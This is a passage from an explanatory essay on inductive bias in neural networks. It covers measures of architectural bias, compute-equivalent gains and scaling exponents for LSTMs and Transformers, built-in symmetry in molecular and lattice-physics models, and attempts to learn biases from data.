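They tried two distributions. For the first, they trained copies of a nine-layer fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, with different random starts and data orderings. For the second, they sampled from a much broader family of smooth functions defined by a Gaussian kernel, a formula that gives similar inputs similar outputs. Hardly any samples reach the target error, so they fitted a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution to the errors they observed and used its tail to estimate the chance of reaching the target.

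| Task | Upper limit (2023) | Kernel functions | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling an inverted pendulum | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 3.4 × 10³² | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot, characters seen only once | 1.8 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

The numbers are in bits, and the two studies used slightly different pendulum tasks. For CIFAR-10, the required bias falls by more than 2,300 bits when the candidates are trained neural networks instead of kernel functions. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that choosing to use a neural network at all supplies much more bias than choosing a particular architecture. The order of the four tasks is the same in every column, which is some evidence that the measure reflects real differences between them.

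The absolute numbers are much less certain. A requirement of 327 bits means that about one trained network in 10⁹⁸ would succeed. That is too rare to observe, so the figure depends on the fitted curve being right far beyond the data. Boopathy and colleagues prove that the sampling error shrinks as they draw more functions, but drawing more doesn't correct the error from fitting a curve of the wrong shape.

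Boopathy and colleagues' results for individual architectures are also odd. DenseNet, a later convolutional network, supplies 507 bits on photographs of house numbers but only 7.2 on CIFAR-10, where AlexNet supplies none. Zero bits means that random networks from the reference distribution do better than the tested network, which is hard to believe of AlexNet because fully connected networks usually do poorly on CIFAR-10. The researchers took the error rates from other people's papers, which may explain some of these odd results.

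### Short rules with large effects

A design of 24,000 bits can supply far more than 24,000 bits of bias in Boopathy and colleagues' sense, because a short assumption can exclude a vast number of possible rules. One example is the assumption that only the number of 1s among a bowl's digits matters. With three attributes, it leaves 16 of the 256 possible rules, so it supplies 4 bits. With 20 attributes, there are 1,048,576 kinds of bowl and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible rules, of which the assumption leaves 2 to the power of 21. It then supplies 1,048,555 bits, though it takes no longer to state.

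The same assumption saves just as many examples. A learner without it has to taste all 1,048,576 kinds to be certain of the rule, while a learner with it needs only 21 bowls, one for each possible number of 1s. Researchers could also measure real architectures this way, by comparing how many training examples two of them need to reach the same error. When computation is scarcer than data, the corresponding measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Both measures are easier to interpret than a count of bits, but they only compare architectures with each other, so neither gives the total bias in a network.

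### Removing convolution partway through training

Convolution is a short rule of this kind. Unlike a fully connected network, a convolutional network shares its weights across the image and limits each unit's input to a small neighbourhood. You can therefore convert it into a fully connected network that computes exactly the same function by filling in zeros for the missing connections and repeating the shared weights at each position.

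d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, used this to find out when the constraints matter. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data and saved copies along the way. They converted each copy and trained it for another 100 passes, with every weight now free to change. For comparison, they trained a standard fully connected network of the same size from the usual random start.

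The convolutional network reached about 72% accuracy, and the standard fully connected one reached 55% or 57.5% (the paper gives both figures). A convolutional network converted into a fully connected one before any training reached 62.5%, even though training could change its convolutional pattern from the start. The networks converted after about 20 passes were the most accurate and outperformed the convolutional network. Those converted near the end of training matched it.

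The standard network could represent every function that the convolutional one could, so the difference comes from what gradient descent finds. In the converted networks, the connections outside the original neighbourhoods made up at most 8% of the total size of the weights, compared with about 97% in the standard network. These new connections learned silhouettes of objects, which were useless alone but improved accuracy when combined with the convolutional part. So convolution was most useful early in training, when it steered the network towards a good region, and later held the network back slightly. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) examines whether a weaker bias would be enough for convolutions to emerge from the images themselves.

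After conversion, d'Ascoli and colleagues used a tenth of the original learning rate, which complicates the comparison because lowering the rate often improves accuracy by itself. The networks converted last had the same lower rate and gained nothing, which is some evidence against the lower rate as the cause of the other networks' gains, though by then they had little left to learn from the training images. The general pattern also held with a different optimiser, and with AlexNet on a version of the task with 100 categories.

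The experiment shows that a rule's length is a poor measure of its effect. Arora and Zhang's referee needs only a few bits to identify a convolutional layer, yet here convolution raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. d'Ascoli and colleagues didn't vary the number of training images, so their result doesn't show how many more images a network without convolution would need to match that gain. The gain would probably shrink with more data. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that convolutional networks do well on small datasets, while Transformers, which assume less about images, need a lot of data to do as well or better.

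## Whether built-in structure matters less as compute grows

In the small image networks that d'Ascoli and colleagues trained, convolution helped most early on and later held the network back slightly. More compute might gradually reduce the benefit of built-in structure in general, as Sutton expects when he says that the gains from such structure plateau. One way to test this is to train two designs at many compute budgets and see whether the gap between them narrows, holds or widens.

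### Compute-equivalent gain and the scaling exponent

For many kinds of network, loss falls with compute along a power law:

$$L(C)=E+a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

C is the training compute, and E is the loss that no model can get below, for instance because the next word of a text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss is the excess loss. The number a sets its overall size, and the scaling exponent α determines how fast it falls as compute grows.

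The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an improved method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Take an old design with constants a and α, and a new one with a′ and α′. If the old design uses compute C, setting the two excess losses equal gives:

$$\text{gain}(C)=\left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha'}C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

The gain is the same at every budget when the exponents are equal, because the power of C disappears, but it grows or shrinks with C when they differ. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the excess loss is 10C^−0.25 for design P, 5C^−0.25 for design Q and 100C^−0.5 for design R.

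| Compute spent on P | P's excess loss | Compute Q needs to match it | Compute R needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.16 | 6.25 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 625 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.316 | 62,500 | 100,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.100 | 6,250,000 | 1,000,000 |

Q always needs one-sixteenth as much compute as P. R needs ten times as much as P at the smallest budget, the same amount at a budget of 10,000, and one-hundredth as much at the largest, so someone who tested only small networks would reject R.

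If built-in structure gives an advantage like Q's, it saves the same fraction of compute at any scale. Sutton's plateau looks more like P compared with R, where P is the structured design. The plateau could also be worse than P's. If the structure rules out the right answer, the loss levels off above E, and no amount of compute will let the structured design match one without that structure.

### LSTMs, Transformers and the 22,000-fold gain

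Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured compute-equivalent gains for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one part at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million weights and recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each step | RMSNorm after each step | 1.87 |
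| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary positions | sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Each gain is less than a factor of 2, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Undoing four of the changes at once gives something close to a 2017 Transformer. If the gains multiplied, this would have caused a 3.55-fold loss, but the loss was only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than it did in a Model T. Testing changes one at a time therefore tends to exaggerate how much each contributed.

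They then trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each architecture. The scaling exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. At these rates, halving the excess loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute for the modern Transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times to get within 2.5. Extrapolating to 2017 compute budgets gives a factor of about 77. So the refinements since 2017 behave roughly like Q, while the step from LSTM to Transformer behaves like R.

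In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each year's models use their weights and data more efficiently than the previous year's. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain at 22,000-fold, but could reproduce only a small fraction of that with small models. Adding generous allowances from other studies for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisers brought their figure to only about 76-fold.

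Their explanation is that most of the gain exists only at large scale. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical large budget in 2023, they extrapolate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a change in how developers divide compute. Developers followed a 2020 rule that put most extra compute into larger models, until researchers found in 2022 that model size and data should grow together. The remaining improvements, including mixtures of experts, contribute a factor of 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

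Ho and colleagues could easily have missed this pattern, because their preferred statistical model gives every architecture the same exponents. If architectures with larger exponents arrived while budgets were growing, the effect would appear in such a model as steady yearly progress. Versions they tried in which the exponents could differ or change over time fitted almost as well, so the historical record doesn't show whether the pattern exists.

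The extrapolation is fragile. A budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs is tens of thousands of times what Gundlach and colleagues could use for training. When they held the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder way of varying the gap gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million.

The LSTM may also have been too weak a baseline. It had a single layer, though two layers did worse at the sizes tested. Its gradients ran back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could attend to 128. Gundlach and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how to scale LSTMs as carefully as they have for Transformers, and that better settings could shrink the gap or change the slope. The much larger xLSTMs that Beck and colleagues trained had a lower loss than Transformers at every budget, so recurrence itself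 probably doesn't flatten the curve. The older LSTM cell's small memory, or the way people trained it, is a more likely cause.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the comparison. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, the compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. The same design choice can therefore look like accelerating progress or a one-time gain, and only the one-time gain is real for someone who already trains Transformers. Compute budgets for notable models have been growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a factor of 2 equals about six months of growth.

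### Convolution and its rivals in vision

Neither the LSTM nor the Transformer builds in much about language, so image networks are a better test of structure that reflects the subject. Suppose a layer turns a 32 by 32 grid of numbers into another grid of the same size. If every output can depend on every input, the layer has 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. A 3 by 3 convolution has nine weights, because it assumes that each output depends only on nearby inputs and that a pattern means the same thing everywhere.

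A Vision Transformer largely drops the assumption about neighbours. It cuts the image into square patches, treats each patch as a token and lets attention connect any two of them from the first layer. It keeps some of convolution's structure, because it applies the same weights to every patch and each patch is itself a small neighbourhood. A plain, fully connected network drops both the assumption about neighbours and the shared weights.

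Plain networks do poorly at small scale, as in d'Ascoli and colleagues' experiment. The plain network there had far more weights than the convolutional one and did far more arithmetic per image, so at matched compute it would probably have done even worse. Nielsen enjoys attempts to recognise handwritten digits with such networks, but calls the attempts stunts.

However, Google's attention-based ViT-H/14 made slightly fewer errors than the convolutional BiT-L when each was trained on 300 million extra images, though convolution usually does better on small datasets. Convolution seems to build in something that a network can otherwise learn from 300 million images, which fits Sutton's prediction. But the comparison doesn't give an exponent or the gap at equal compute, so it can't show whether convolution becomes a handicap at large scale or merely stops being an advantage.

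Differences in training methods also make it harder to compare older and newer designs. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that later image classifiers needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match its performance, but architecture may not explain all of that reduction. They also describe how Karpathy cut the error rate of LeCun's 1989 handwritten-digit network by 60% by updating the loss function, the optimiser and the measures against overfitting, without changing the network's size.

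### Rotation in molecules and moving objects

Convolution's assumptions are only roughly true of photographs. In physics and chemistry, some assumptions are exactly true. If a network predicts the force on each atom of a molecule and someone turns the molecule by 90 degrees, the correct forces turn by 90 degrees too. A network with this property for every rotation is equivariant to rotation:

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

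Here x is the molecule, g is any rotation and f is the network. Designers can guarantee equivariance by building the network only from equivariant operations. Alternatively, they can leave the network unconstrained and train it on randomly rotated copies of the data, which is called augmentation.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is the best-known case of dropping the guarantee. AlphaFold 2 had rotational equivariance built in, but AlphaFold 3 doesn't. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move towards plain Transformers and data augmentation, which perform about as well with simpler code and less computation. It also notes that this work covers only a few kinds of symmetry, including some that Transformers learn easily.

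AlphaFold 3 is weak evidence about symmetry because its developers changed much else at the same time. More controlled comparisons often favour equivariance. *Zatom-1* (2026) compares an unconstrained model of molecules and materials with a rotation-equivariant counterpart, which learned faster and scored higher on molecules. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) reports a similar result for a quantity that summarises how molecules line up. Augmentation improved the unconstrained networks, but the equivariant ones still did better.

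*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) examined whether built-in symmetry matters less as compute grows. It compared a standard Transformer with a network that was as similar as possible but equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Each network received the positions of simulated falling and colliding objects at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next.

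At every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the equivariant network had about half the loss of the standard one. The exponents were 0.268 for the standard network and 0.236 for the equivariant one, with overlapping margins of error, so this is nearly the case of P and Q. With an exponent of about 0.25, halving the loss takes about 16 times the compute. The ratio between the fitted losses falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but that may be noise.

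Brehmer and colleagues separately varied the amount of data at a fixed compute budget. With few examples, the equivariant network did far better than the standard one, though augmentation closed the gap when the standard network saw the same examples thousands of times. With unlimited data, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead. This result contradicts the common view that symmetry matters only when data are scarce, at least when compute is measured in FLOPs. The lead may be smaller when compute is measured in hours, because the equivariant operations run less efficiently on current chips. Both networks also had a good deal of physics built in. Each moved every object as a rigid whole, which improved the predictions substantially, but nobody tested whether that advantage would last.

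Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building symmetry into a network grows with compute. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms.

| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent | Extra compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
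| Plain message-passing network | no constraint | 0.142 | 132-fold |
| EGNN | tracks arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | also tracks more complex directional patterns | 0.403 | 6-fold |

The pattern was the same when compute was measured in GPU-hours. Penalising the plain network for breaking the symmetry left the exponent unchanged, and training took six times as much compute because each example needed five rotated copies.

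The differences are striking, but the networks differ in much more than symmetry. The plain network got worse with more layers, and the study left out ordinary Transformers because their training became unstable. The plain network's small exponent may therefore reflect poor design as much as missing symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues found no clear difference in exponent between two well-matched Transformers, which makes this explanation more likely, though their tasks also differed from those in the first study.

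*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for unconstrained networks. Its Point-Edge Transformer (PET) learns rotational symmetry from augmented data. PET was used to predict how molecules respond to electric fields, their magnetic resonance signals, and the distribution of electrons. It matched or beat other groups' released models, usually with less computation, and fitted 2 to 14 times as many atoms into a chip's memory as the equivariant models did. As PET grew from 2.8 to 64.9 million weights, it became more accurate and violated the symmetry less.

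Those violations mattered little for most purposes. PET's worst predictions of how molecules absorb and scatter light involved chemistry that was rare in the training data, and averaging the predictions over many orientations rarely helped. The main exception was the electron distribution, where the error from broken symmetry was at least half as large as the remaining error for the most complex directional patterns. Making the network bigger reduced both errors at about the same rate.

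Abbott and colleagues compared finished models that different groups had trained in different ways, and measured the compute needed to run them. Brehmer and colleagues, like Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, measured the compute needed for training. Equivariance could save training compute and still be the worse choice for a chemist running a million-step simulation.

### Lattice field theory

Some symmetries are much harder to learn than rotation. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who wrote in reply to Sutton's essay that a few problems, such as lattice field theory, are "~hopeless with traditional deep learning" but become workable with the symmetries built in. Cranmer suspected that learning without them takes exponentially more data and compute. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that the bitter lesson applies mainly where knowledge of the subject is weak or hard to put into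 mathematics.

Physicists use lattice field theory to calculate the behaviour of quantum fields, including the one that holds atomic nuclei together. They replace space and time with a grid and draw random configurations of the field, with probabilities given by the theory. Standard methods change one configuration a little at a time, and they take an extremely long time to produce an independent sample near the most interesting settings. A network can instead learn to turn simple random numbers directly into configurations.

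Cranmer and Rezende had both worked on such a network. Kanwar, Albergo and colleagues (2020), in *Equivariant flow-based sampling for lattice gauge theory*, a team that included them, studied a theory in which each link between neighbouring grid points carries an angle θ. Its gauge symmetry means that one can pick any number ω at every grid point and change the links accordingly, without changing the physics:

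$$\theta_{xy}\;\to\;\theta_{xy}+\omega_x-\omega_y$$

When you add the four angles around a small square of the grid, every ω appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the change leaves the total the same. Kanwar and colleagues designed each layer so that it computes its changes to the links from the totals around such closed loops, which guarantees the symmetry.

The network with built-in symmetry trained successfully even close to the difficult settings, while networks of similar size without it failed to learn under the same training procedure. For one global property of the field, the network with built-in symmetry was about 1,500 times as efficient as one standard method and 200 times as efficient as another.

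The size of the symmetry probably explains why augmentation works for molecules and not here. Three angles describe any rotation, so trying ten values of each takes 1,000 copies of a molecule. A grid of 16 by 16 points has 256 independent choices of ω, so the same procedure would take 10²⁵⁶ copies. This doesn't prove Cranmer's guess, because a network can learn a pattern without seeing every combination. Kanwar and colleagues showed that one training procedure failed at one scale, but didn't measure how the difficulty grows with compute. Their result doesn't establish that the task is "hopeless", though a larger budget would have to close a large gap.

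Later work also supports building symmetries into the network. Gerdes, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Lattice Quantum Field Theories with Equivariant Continuous Flows*, studied a simpler field whose grid can be shifted, turned or reflected. On a 32 by 32 grid, building in those symmetries reduced the number of weights in each part of their network from about a million to about 150. When they left the symmetries out, the network learned them only approximately. *NeuMC* (2025), which describes software for this kind of sampling, says that a network could learn a symmetry in principle but in practice may miss whole groups of equivalent configurations. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) reports that networks that respect shifts of the grid are more accurate than those that don't.

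Even in lattice gauge theory, researchers don't build in every symmetry they know. *Generalizable Equivariant Diffusion Models for Non-Abelian Lattice Gauge Theory* (2026) calls it "indispensable" to implement the symmetries correctly, and describes a network that respects gauge transformations and shifts. It adds that exact rotation and mirror symmetry are hard to achieve without much more computation.

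### Structure that restricts and structure that helps

Equivariance is a restriction in the sense used earlier, since an equivariant network cannot represent a function that breaks the symmetry. But no such function could be the right answer, so the restriction excludes only wrong answers and does not reduce accuracy. More compute is therefore no reason to remove it.

A restriction becomes harmful when it also rules out correct answers, which can happen by accident. Equivariant networks describe the surroundings of an atom with patterns of increasing angular order. Order 0 is a single number with no direction, order 1 is an arrow, and higher orders have more lobes. With the simplest method, the computation needed grows as the sixth power of the highest order, so designers often stop at a low order and multiply simple patterns together to get the complex ones.

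Abbott and colleagues tested this shortcut on gold crystals with slightly displaced atoms. They fitted an equivariant network called MACE to one 64-atom structure and tested it on 99 others, with targets up to order 6. MACE learned and generalised every target whose order it represented directly. It also fitted the targets it could reach only by multiplication, but on new structures it often predicted these no better than predicting zero would. It couldn't fit targets that multiplication couldn't reach. Multiplication recovered little because a gold atom's neighbours are arranged so regularly that the low-order patterns nearly cancel out, which leaves only numbers close to zero to multiply. PET handled every order, though its smallest version needed separate output layers to do so.

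MACE with all the orders also generalised, so the damage came from the cutoff that designers had added to save compute, not from the symmetry. The same distinction explains why Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's eSEN network scaled better when they raised its highest order from 2 to 4. Both versions are equally symmetric, but the second can represent more, so the improvement came from loosening a restriction.

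Like the cutoff, the LSTM's fixed-size memory excludes functions that language needs, and a more capable memory seems to help more as compute grows. Convolution lies in between, because its assumptions are mostly right about images, but a large network with enough data gains a little from relaxing them. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) describes a way to learn during training how strictly each layer should obey a symmetry. In generating the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, this method balanced precision and coverage better than either strict or unconstrained networks.

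Other structure rules out little or nothing that a model could learn, but reduces the compute needed to learn it. Examples include normalising before each step instead of after it and using a better optimiser. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, these choices saved about the same fraction of compute at every budget tried, so their relative benefit neither shrank nor grew with scale.

A designer can't reliably learn from small experiments which kind of structure a new idea contains. An assumption that is slightly wrong may save a lot of compute at first, and its harm may show only after the network has learned nearly everything else. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that some designs would look worse at small scale and better at large scale, as R did. Finding such designs takes training runs at several compute budgets, which favours the few organisations that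 can afford the large runs.

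## Learning a bias from data instead of designing it

Designers often can't tell in advance which assumptions will still help a larger network, so they may prefer to let the network learn them. A learned bias can be stored in a network's weights or take the form of a learned update rule, which is a network that computes changes to another network's weights. Sutton's advice to build in only meta-methods relies on this kind of learning. But people still have to supply the training data and a first learning procedure, and these can contain a lot of human knowledge.

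### Local connections in plain image networks

d'Ascoli and colleagues gave a fully connected network the benefits of convolution by starting it from a convolutional one. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Behnam Neyshabur of Google tried to get them from a random start. Neyshabur first checked which part of convolution matters most, by comparing a shallow convolutional network with two looser versions. One kept the local connections but had separate weights at every position, and the other connected every unit to the whole image. After 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10, the convolutional network reached 87.05% accuracy, the local one 85.86% and the fully connected one 78.63%. Local connections therefore account for about seven of the eight percentage points between the extremes, and weight sharing for about one.

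A fully connected network becomes local if training sets its long-distance weights to zero. Neyshabur's method, β-lasso, encourages this with two additions to gradient descent:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\big(\nabla L(\theta)+\lambda\,\text{sign}(\theta)\big),\qquad \theta_i\leftarrow 0\ \text{ if }\ |\theta_i|<\beta\lambda$$

Here θ is the weights, L the loss and η the learning rate. At each step, the λ term moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, and the update then sets any weight with magnitude below βλ to zero. A weight stays nonzero only if it reduces the loss enough to offset this shrinkage.

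With β-lasso, the fully connected network's accuracy rose to 85.19%. Most of its first-layer units ended up connected to a single neighbourhood of the image. They skipped some pixels within that neighbourhood, apparently because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information. The penalty does not refer to images, and the method would work equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way.

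However, Neyshabur supplied more than the penalty. The layer widths came from the convolutional network, and a network with the same depth and number of weights but different widths reached only 75.12% without β-lasso. The penalty worked better when it was stronger in the layer that replaced the convolution. All the networks trained on randomly altered images, which requires someone to know which alterations leave the label unchanged. The networks didn't learn weight sharing, because β-lasso doesn't favor repeated weights. Neyshabur left that problem for later work.

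Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, got local connections without any penalty. They generated artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels and trained a plain network with 100 hidden units to tell whether brightness varied over short or long distances. Accuracy passed 98%, and about half the hidden units came to rely on one small region each. To measure this, they calculated the inverse participation ratio of each unit's weights w:

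$$\text{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}$$

The ratio is 1 for a unit that uses a single pixel and 1/784 for one that uses all 784 equally. In related experiments, the regions spread over the whole image, and on one-dimensional inputs the units' weights strongly resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt made images with the same correlations between pairs of pixels as the originals, but without sharp edges. The network classified these almost as well, yet no local units appeared. The local structure therefore came from patterns that involve more than two pixels at a time, such as edges, which photographs also have. The network trained on a new image at every step, and another version used 40 million stored images, 800 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set. Less data might have been enough, but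 the amount used may help explain why ordinary training on ordinary datasets hadn't produced convolutions before.

### A prior for an LSTM

When designers know which bias they want but can't express it as an architecture, they can instead train the network on data that reflects it. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) wanted to give an LSTM a bias toward languages with short descriptions. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as "one or more copies of AB". They generated 25,000 of them with a program that randomly combines a few basic operations, such as joining and repeating, so languages that need few operations come up most often.

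The LSTM then went through model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights from which a short training run gives good results. For each language i, the procedure copies the network, trains the copy on some strings and tests it on others. It then adjusts the original so that the next copy would do better:

$$\theta'_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta'_i)$$

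Here θ stands for the starting weights, θ′ᵢ for the copy's weights after training, and α and β for two learning rates. The formula shows one training step, but McCoy and Griffiths used up to 20. The gradient in the second part is computed back through the copy's training, so it measures how the starting weights affected the result of that training.

On 56 formal languages left out of this practice, the LSTM performed nearly as well as an earlier symbolic program that reasons explicitly about possible rules. The same LSTM with a random start needed about ten times as many examples as the symbolic program. The effect on English was much smaller. After training on 8.5 million words parents spoke to their children, the LSTM had a perplexity of 19.67 with the learned start and 19.75 without it. The learned start helped more when a small LSTM was trained on only a thirty-second of the text, lowering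 perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

McCoy and Griffiths chose the basic operations by hand. They considered using the symbolic program's operations, but 94.4% of the languages in a sample contained only one string, so they wrote their own. A 21-kilobyte Python file generates the entire practice set. The bias is arguably still designed by hand, but it is in the network's weights instead of its architecture. The results also depended on the architecture and the learning procedure. The method worked less well with Transformers, and ordinary training on all 25,000 languages merged into one dataset gave much worse results.

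Well and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object that this procedure provides a good starting point but not a prior. A Bayesian prior counts against complicated rules for as long as learning continues, but here nothing keeps the network near its starting point once training begins. McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes, the loss on new strings rose, most clearly in languages with many possible strings, which suggests that the network was memorising the training strings.

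They also tested whether the network could count. In one language, every string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 A's, the network correctly predicted where a string ends only for strings with up to 38 A's. Training on a hundred times as much data raised this limit only to 45. An LSTM can represent exact counting, and the symbolic program had found the exact rule.

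Strings with more than 38 A's have a probability of about one in five million in this language, so those failures hardly affect average performance. But the network's average loss was also 12% above the best possible, so its problems weren't confined to rare strings. The learned initialization gives the LSTM a bias, but a much weaker one than McCoy and Griffiths set out to copy.

### Brackets before English

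Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used ordinary training instead of MAML. They trained Transformers first on a formal language and then on English web text.

| Artificial language | Example | Effect on learning English |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket, properly nested | ((())) | helped |
| 64 kinds of bracket, properly nested | ([{}]) | helped more |
| 64 kinds of bracket, where pairs may cross | ([{])} | helped most |
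| A string followed by its copy | 123123 | no help |
| Random symbols | none | made it worse |

Pairs of brackets can sit inside one another, as phrases do in sentences, and models don't learn this from copying. Hu and colleagues think the crossing brackets worked best because Transformers can learn them in a way that also works on longer strings. If so, a useful bias has to suit the architecture as well as the subject. Artificial data that matched the statistics of short runs of brackets, but ignored the rule for pairing them, helped less than the brackets did.

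To see what carried over from brackets to English, Hu and colleagues found the half of a network's attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After the network had learned English, they switched off the other half. The network did better than when they kept a random half, so it was still using what it had learned from brackets.

The largest model had a billion weights. Training it first on about 30 million tokens of brackets cut the total number of tokens it needed to reach the same loss by 33%, from 1.63 billion to 1.10 billion. Longer training on brackets eventually did harm. The model was trained on fewer than two tokens per weight, far fewer than developers normally use, so the reduction could be smaller in a full-length training run.

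*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports similar savings with data from formal languages and other simple algorithms, in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Such data made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the total. Models trained on this data first needed 55% of the usual data to reach the same loss on natural language, 67% on code and 86% on informal mathematics. The saving on natural language is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.8, close to the largest that Gundlach and colleagues measured for a single change to a small Transformer.

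### Can ordinary training teach a bias about categories?

In all these experiments, people chose practice data to instil a bias. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, asked whether next-word prediction would produce a bias without that practice. Children learn that balls are round and blocks are square, and also that shape tends to define a kind of object. A child with this expectation can apply a new noun to other objects of the same shape after one example. Psychologists call this expectation an overhypothesis because it is a generalisation about generalisations.

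Cacioli trained Transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million weights on sentences like "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which the made-up adjectives stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. Each of 32 nouns always had the same shape, while colour and texture varied. The models chose correctly between two shapes every time for nouns from training, but only 50% to 52% of the time for new nouns, about what guessing would give. Cacioli concluded that they had retrieved examples without learning the higher-order rule that each noun has a fixed shape.

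The score on new nouns is poor evidence for this, because the models had no information about which shape belonged to a new noun, so even a learner that understood the rule perfectly would have had to guess. In a more informative test, Cacioli gave the models one sentence about a new object and then asked for its shape. The correct shape's average rank improved from 5.65 to 4.28, but it improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had picked up the shape without connecting it to the noun. Even this result has another possible explanation, because the models represented all new nouns almost identically and could hardly tell them apart.

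The best evidence for Cacioli's view comes from a version of the experiment in which shape defined some categories and texture defined others. For the texture categories, the models were right 98% to 100% of the time when the sentence pattern revealed the answer, but only 14% to 24% when they had just the noun. They had evidently learned sentence patterns instead of facts about categories. Cacioli suspects that the small number of patterns encouraged this, and cites research in which Transformers learned a method that generalised from varied training data but a shortcut from uniform data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about large language models, which train on far more varied text.

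### Training a network to be the learner

Varied data matter even more when the goal is a network that can learn new tasks by itself. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) pursues this goal with as little built-in machinery as possible. Each training sequence is a different task, in which the Transformer reads a series of labeled examples and predicts the label of one more. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network learns a new task without a hand-written learning rule, using only what attention retrieves from the examples in its input.

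Whether a network learns such a rule depends largely on the number of tasks it is trained on. With only a few, it can memorise the answers to each task and use the examples just to recognise which task it has been given. Memorising takes more space with every added task, while a general learning procedure takes the same space however many there are, so with enough tasks the general procedure should take less space. The 2022 study found transitions between networks that memorise and networks that learn a general procedure, depending on the number of tasks, the size of the model and the details of training.

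Researchers can easily create many tasks by relabelling existing data. Ten labels can be assigned to ten image categories in 3,628,800 ways, and when the assignment is random, the network can learn what each label means only from the examples in the sequence. But these tasks all use the same kind of images, so people still decide what the network will be good at learning. They also supply the architecture and the outer training procedure.

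### Learned optimisers

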